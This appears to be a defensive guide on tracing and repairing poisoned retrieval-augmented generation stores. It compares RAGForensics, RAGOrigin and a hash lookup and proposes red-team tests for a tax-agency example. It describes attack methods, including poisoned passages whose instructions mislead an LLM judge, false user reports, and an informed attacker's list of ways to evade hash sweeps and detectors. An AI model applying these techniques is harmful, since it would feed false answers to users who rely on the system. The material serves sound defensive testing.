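Some incidents start with a user's complaint rather than a failed hash check. The operator then has a question and a wrong answer, and has to find the passage responsible. If the log lists the passages used, a program can look up each one's record. If the log doesn't list them, or the store has no records, the program has to infer the cause from the text.

RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call the first tracing system for RAG, does this with a language model as judge:

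1. Retrieve the passages closest to the user's question.
2. Ask the judge whether each passage tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. Set aside the passages the judge flags, and retrieve more to replace them.
4. Stop when the judge has cleared enough passages to fill the prompt.

In tests with three attacks and three question sets, the tracing method missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. Each combination of attack and question set had only 50 wrong answers to trace.

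The program can then rerun the question without the flagged passages. If the wrong answer stays the same, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error didn't come from an attack. That is reasonable when the attacker has added passages to a store that still contains the right ones. If the altered tax page was the only source for the deduction, the model may guess or decline to answer once the page is removed, so the operator should restore the approved copy before rerunning the question.

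RAGOrigin, a later system from an overlapping team, replaces the judge's yes or no with a score. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, describe how it first narrows the search. The program ranks the store by similarity to the question and gives the model one group of passages at a time, usually five. It stops once half of the groups it has tried no longer produce the wrong answer. Each passage *u* in those groups then gets a responsibility score:

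RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the passage's similarity to the question. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. The program puts all three scores on a common scale, splits the passages into two clusters by score, and treats the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

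In the main tests, RAGOrigin missed at most 1% of poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean ones. Removing the flagged passages cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. In the same tests, RAGForensics did badly against attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Against one such attack, Phantom, it missed 79% of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in the poisoned passages that mislead the judge. The finding is more convincing because the same team built RAGForensics.

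Both systems assume that the user's report is honest, so an attacker can also exploit them by submitting a false report. Suppose the store correctly gives $15,750 for 2025, and someone reports that figure as wrong. RAGForensics tells its judge to ignore the truth, so the judge will probably flag every passage that supports the correct amount. RAGOrigin has a related weakness because its clustering splits the passages into two groups even if none is false. The operator should therefore use either system to choose passages for quarantine and review, and never to delete them automatically.

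Neither paper tests in-place edits, where the operator may want to know which words are false as well as which passage contains them. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) proposes tracing an answer to a particular span of characters. If an approved copy exists, a word-level comparison is a simpler way to find the same span.

### Lookup against inference

Kapelinski and Kreutz timed all three methods on the same 1,000 passages, half of them poisoned.

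| Method | Time per passage | Model requests per passage | Poisoned passages found | Clean passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGtrap | 78.7 microseconds | 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| RAGOrigin | 64.5 milliseconds | 2 | 100% | 1% |
| RAGForensics | 1.7 seconds | 1 | 96% | 13% |

The comparison is uneven, as Kapelinski and Kreutz acknowledge, because RAGtrap reads a record made in advance, while the other two infer from the text which passages are to blame. The lookup identifies who supplied a passage but not whether it is poisoned, so the last two columns don't apply to it. An operator whose store has no records can't use RAGtrap.

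The gap between the two inference methods also depends on the setup. Both ran on a small local model here, which probably explains why RAGForensics wrongly flagged 13% of clean passages, compared with at most 2.7% with GPT-4o-mini. In the RAGOrigin paper, the two methods took similar amounts of time, and RAGOrigin needed about two seconds per incident on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors. Even 1.7 seconds per passage is fast enough for an investigation of a few dozen passages.

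RAGtrap's lookup works only if the investigator has exactly the text that entered the store. Kapelinski and Kreutz rewrote some of the 500 poisoned passages, as might happen if an investigator copied them from an answer log. They then measured recall, the share of passages that the program traced to a single source. Recall was 0.99 with no rewriting, 0.69 when each passage had a 30% chance of being rewritten, and 0.50 when the chance was 50%. Even with no rewriting, the program did not trace five passages to a single source, because two suppliers had provided each of them word for word.

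These figures follow almost entirely from the design. A rewritten passage always fails an exact lookup, so recall with 30% of passages rewritten should be about 0.99 × 0.7, or 0.69. The experiment doesn't show how often investigators will have rewritten text. They can mostly avoid the problem by using the suspect passage's logged identifier to read it from the store. After an in-place edit, the text in the store won't match either, but the identifier still leads to the passage's record.

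### Check that the repair worked

When AI agents try to repair their memory, they often leave harmful entries behind or remove good ones. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted harmful entries through ordinary tasks in 310 scenarios, using 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. They then gave the agent a general request to clean up its memory. In 56.1% of the cases where the harmful entry had reached memory, the agent removed or neutralised it and kept every good entry.

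Chen and colleagues judged a repair by what the memory contained afterward, not by the agent's claim that it had deleted something. An operator should check a document store the same way. Replacing an agent's built-in memory with another system changed the repair rate by up to 41.3 percentage points, so repair depends on the memory software as well as the model.

Removing the right entry usually restores good answers. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the planted entry and searching again produced a clean response in more than 90% of the cases that had gone wrong. Some of the remaining cases may need another repair, so the procedure ends by asking the question again. Munirathinam argues that records of origin are the strongest tool for recovering a poisoned memory, but developed both a format that includes such records and the companion benchmark used to support the claim.

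### Plant changes on purpose

An operator should test these measures before an insider attacks, ideally on a full copy of the store with the same extractor, splitter, retriever and model as the live system. *Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems don't index documents verbatim and that earlier attack tests often ignored this. The operator should therefore add new false documents through the loader, but make simulated insider edits directly in the copy.

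| Planted change | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change | Curly quotation marks replace straight ones | Log it, restore the approved bytes and answer normally |
| Number edit | $15,000 becomes $15,500 | Withhold the passage and use the reviewed copy |
| Negation | "May not claim" becomes "may claim" | Withhold the passage and use the reviewed copy |
| Deletion | The exception for dependants disappears | Report a missing passage at the next sweep and restore it |
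| Restored old copy | Last year's $14,600 returns with its old signed record | Reject the old version |
| Altered vector | The text is intact but its embedding points to another topic | Recompute the embedding |
| Authorised update | A reviewer approves $15,750 and signs a new record | Accept the new text |

The last row is a control. A system that blocks every change would pass the other tests for harmful edits and fail this one.

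Five measures cover most of what the operator needs to know:

- Detection rate: the share of harmful changes that the system catches before it uses the passage.
- False-alarm rate: the share of harmless changes and untouched passages that it withholds or sends to a person.
- Attack success rate: the share of targeted questions on which it gives the false answer.
- Ordinary accuracy: the share of questions about unaltered passages that it answers correctly, with refusals counted separately.
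- Time to repair: the time from the edit until the store, caches and summaries no longer contain the false text.

Refusals matter because a system that declines every question has an attack success rate of zero. False alarms should count only after the harmless changes have gone through the sorting steps, because an exact hash check rejects every changed text by design.

Testers should also measure the detection rate separately for each kind of change. A system that catches all 100 number edits in a test but none of the 20 deletions has an overall detection rate of 83%, even though anyone could delete a passage without being detected.

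### Turn the weighting off

A test of the complete system doesn't show which part of it works, so the operator should run the same questions four times: with neither hash checks nor trust weighting, with each alone, and with both. Suppose number edits succeed on 40% of questions with no defence, 38% with weighting alone, and 2% with hash checks, whether or not weighting is on. The hash checks would then account for nearly all of the reduction, and weighting would be worth keeping only if it helped against something else.

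A false page from a new website matches its own hash, so the checks can't stop it, but weighting could. Each kind of attack therefore needs its own four runs. The runs should also include ordinary questions, because weighting can push a correct passage from an unfamiliar source out of the prompt.

The operator also needs to test the system against an attacker who knows the defence's rules. Mohanty and colleagues got past their own TriShieldRAG by leaving the question out of the false documents and giving them plausible titles. The attack then succeeded 85% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 86% with no defence.

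For the system in the tax example, an informed attacker might:

- make an edit just after a sweep and reverse it just before the next one
- write "fifteen thousand five hundred" to avoid a program that looks for digits
- add a space to the exception for dependants, hoping that the system will withdraw it
- move a genuine old record to the live collection
- put a false claim in a public comment that an official notice will quote
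- report correct answers as wrong

Someone other than the system's developer should design these attacks, since developers tend to test for the failures they have already thought of. The operator should then repeat every successful attack after each change to the extractor, the index or the model.

### What zero failures can show

Patil's first version of RAGShield had no successful attacks in 200 questions for each of five kinds of attacker. Even so, a defence that fails 1% of the time will pass a test of 200 independent questions about 13% of the time. When there are no failures in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate, is:

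upper limit = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For 200 trials, the limit is 3.84 / 203.84, or about 1.9%. If the agency's system received 10,000 questions like those in the test, up to about 190 wrong answers would be consistent with the result. To bring the limit below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,840 trials without a failure.

The limit can be higher still, because many attacks in a test would have failed anyway. Without any defence, the five attacks in Patil's test succeeded on between 8% and 13% of the questions. The first insider attack succeeded on 16 of the 200, so RAGShield had only 16 successes to prevent. With no failures in 16 trials, the upper limit is 19%. All five attacks together had 97 successes, which gives a limit of 3.8% if they count as independent. An operator should therefore report how many attacks succeeded both with the defence off and with it on.

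The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future attacks. Asking 200 questions about one altered passage is closer to one trial than to 200. If no attacks that edit numbers succeed in testing, that result doesn't limit how often attacks that delete text could succeed.

Much of the published evidence has similar problems. Patil used a store of 500 passages and compared RAGShield with simplified rebuilds of two other defences. The rebuilt RobustRAG let through one attack in 200 at worst, so it did only one question worse than RAGShield's perfect score. Zhang and colleagues compared RAGForensics with six methods they had adapted from other purposes, because no established tracing methods existed. The RAGOrigin tests are broader, with seven question sets, 15 attacks and stores of up to 16.7 million texts, but most of the rival methods were also adapted. These results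 are useful for deciding what to try, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well a defence will work on an agency's own documents.

### A store that already contains false passages

Most operators will add these checks to a store that has existed for years, and hashing it now won't reveal false passages already in it. Some detectors also use existing passages to evaluate new ones, so earlier poisoning can make those detectors accept later poisoning.

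Patil measured this effect by putting false documents into the store before turning RAGShield on.

| False documents already in the store | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0–5.2% |
| 2% | 0% | 0–5.2% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 2.2–13.8% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 6.9–22.7% |

Patil describes RAGShield as robust up to 2%, but the test is too small to show that. The width of the intervals implies about 70 questions per row, so the attack success rates of 5.7% and 12.9% represent four and nine successful attacks. At 2%, the store contained only four false documents. The direction of the result is still believable because a contradiction detector will miss a false claim that trusted passages also contain.

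The starting store therefore needs its own review, using sources outside it. Reading a random sample helps estimate how many passages are false, but it can't show that the store is safe, because PoisonedRAG needed only five false passages per question. If a reviewer reads 300 passages and finds none that are false, the true share could still be 1.3%, or about 13,000 passages in a million.

It is more practical to start with the passages behind the answers that could do the most harm. The agency might first check every passage that contains a current tax amount, then those that users ask about most often, and leave old press releases until later. The operator can hash the unreviewed passages immediately to detect any later edit, but should record that nobody has reviewed them.
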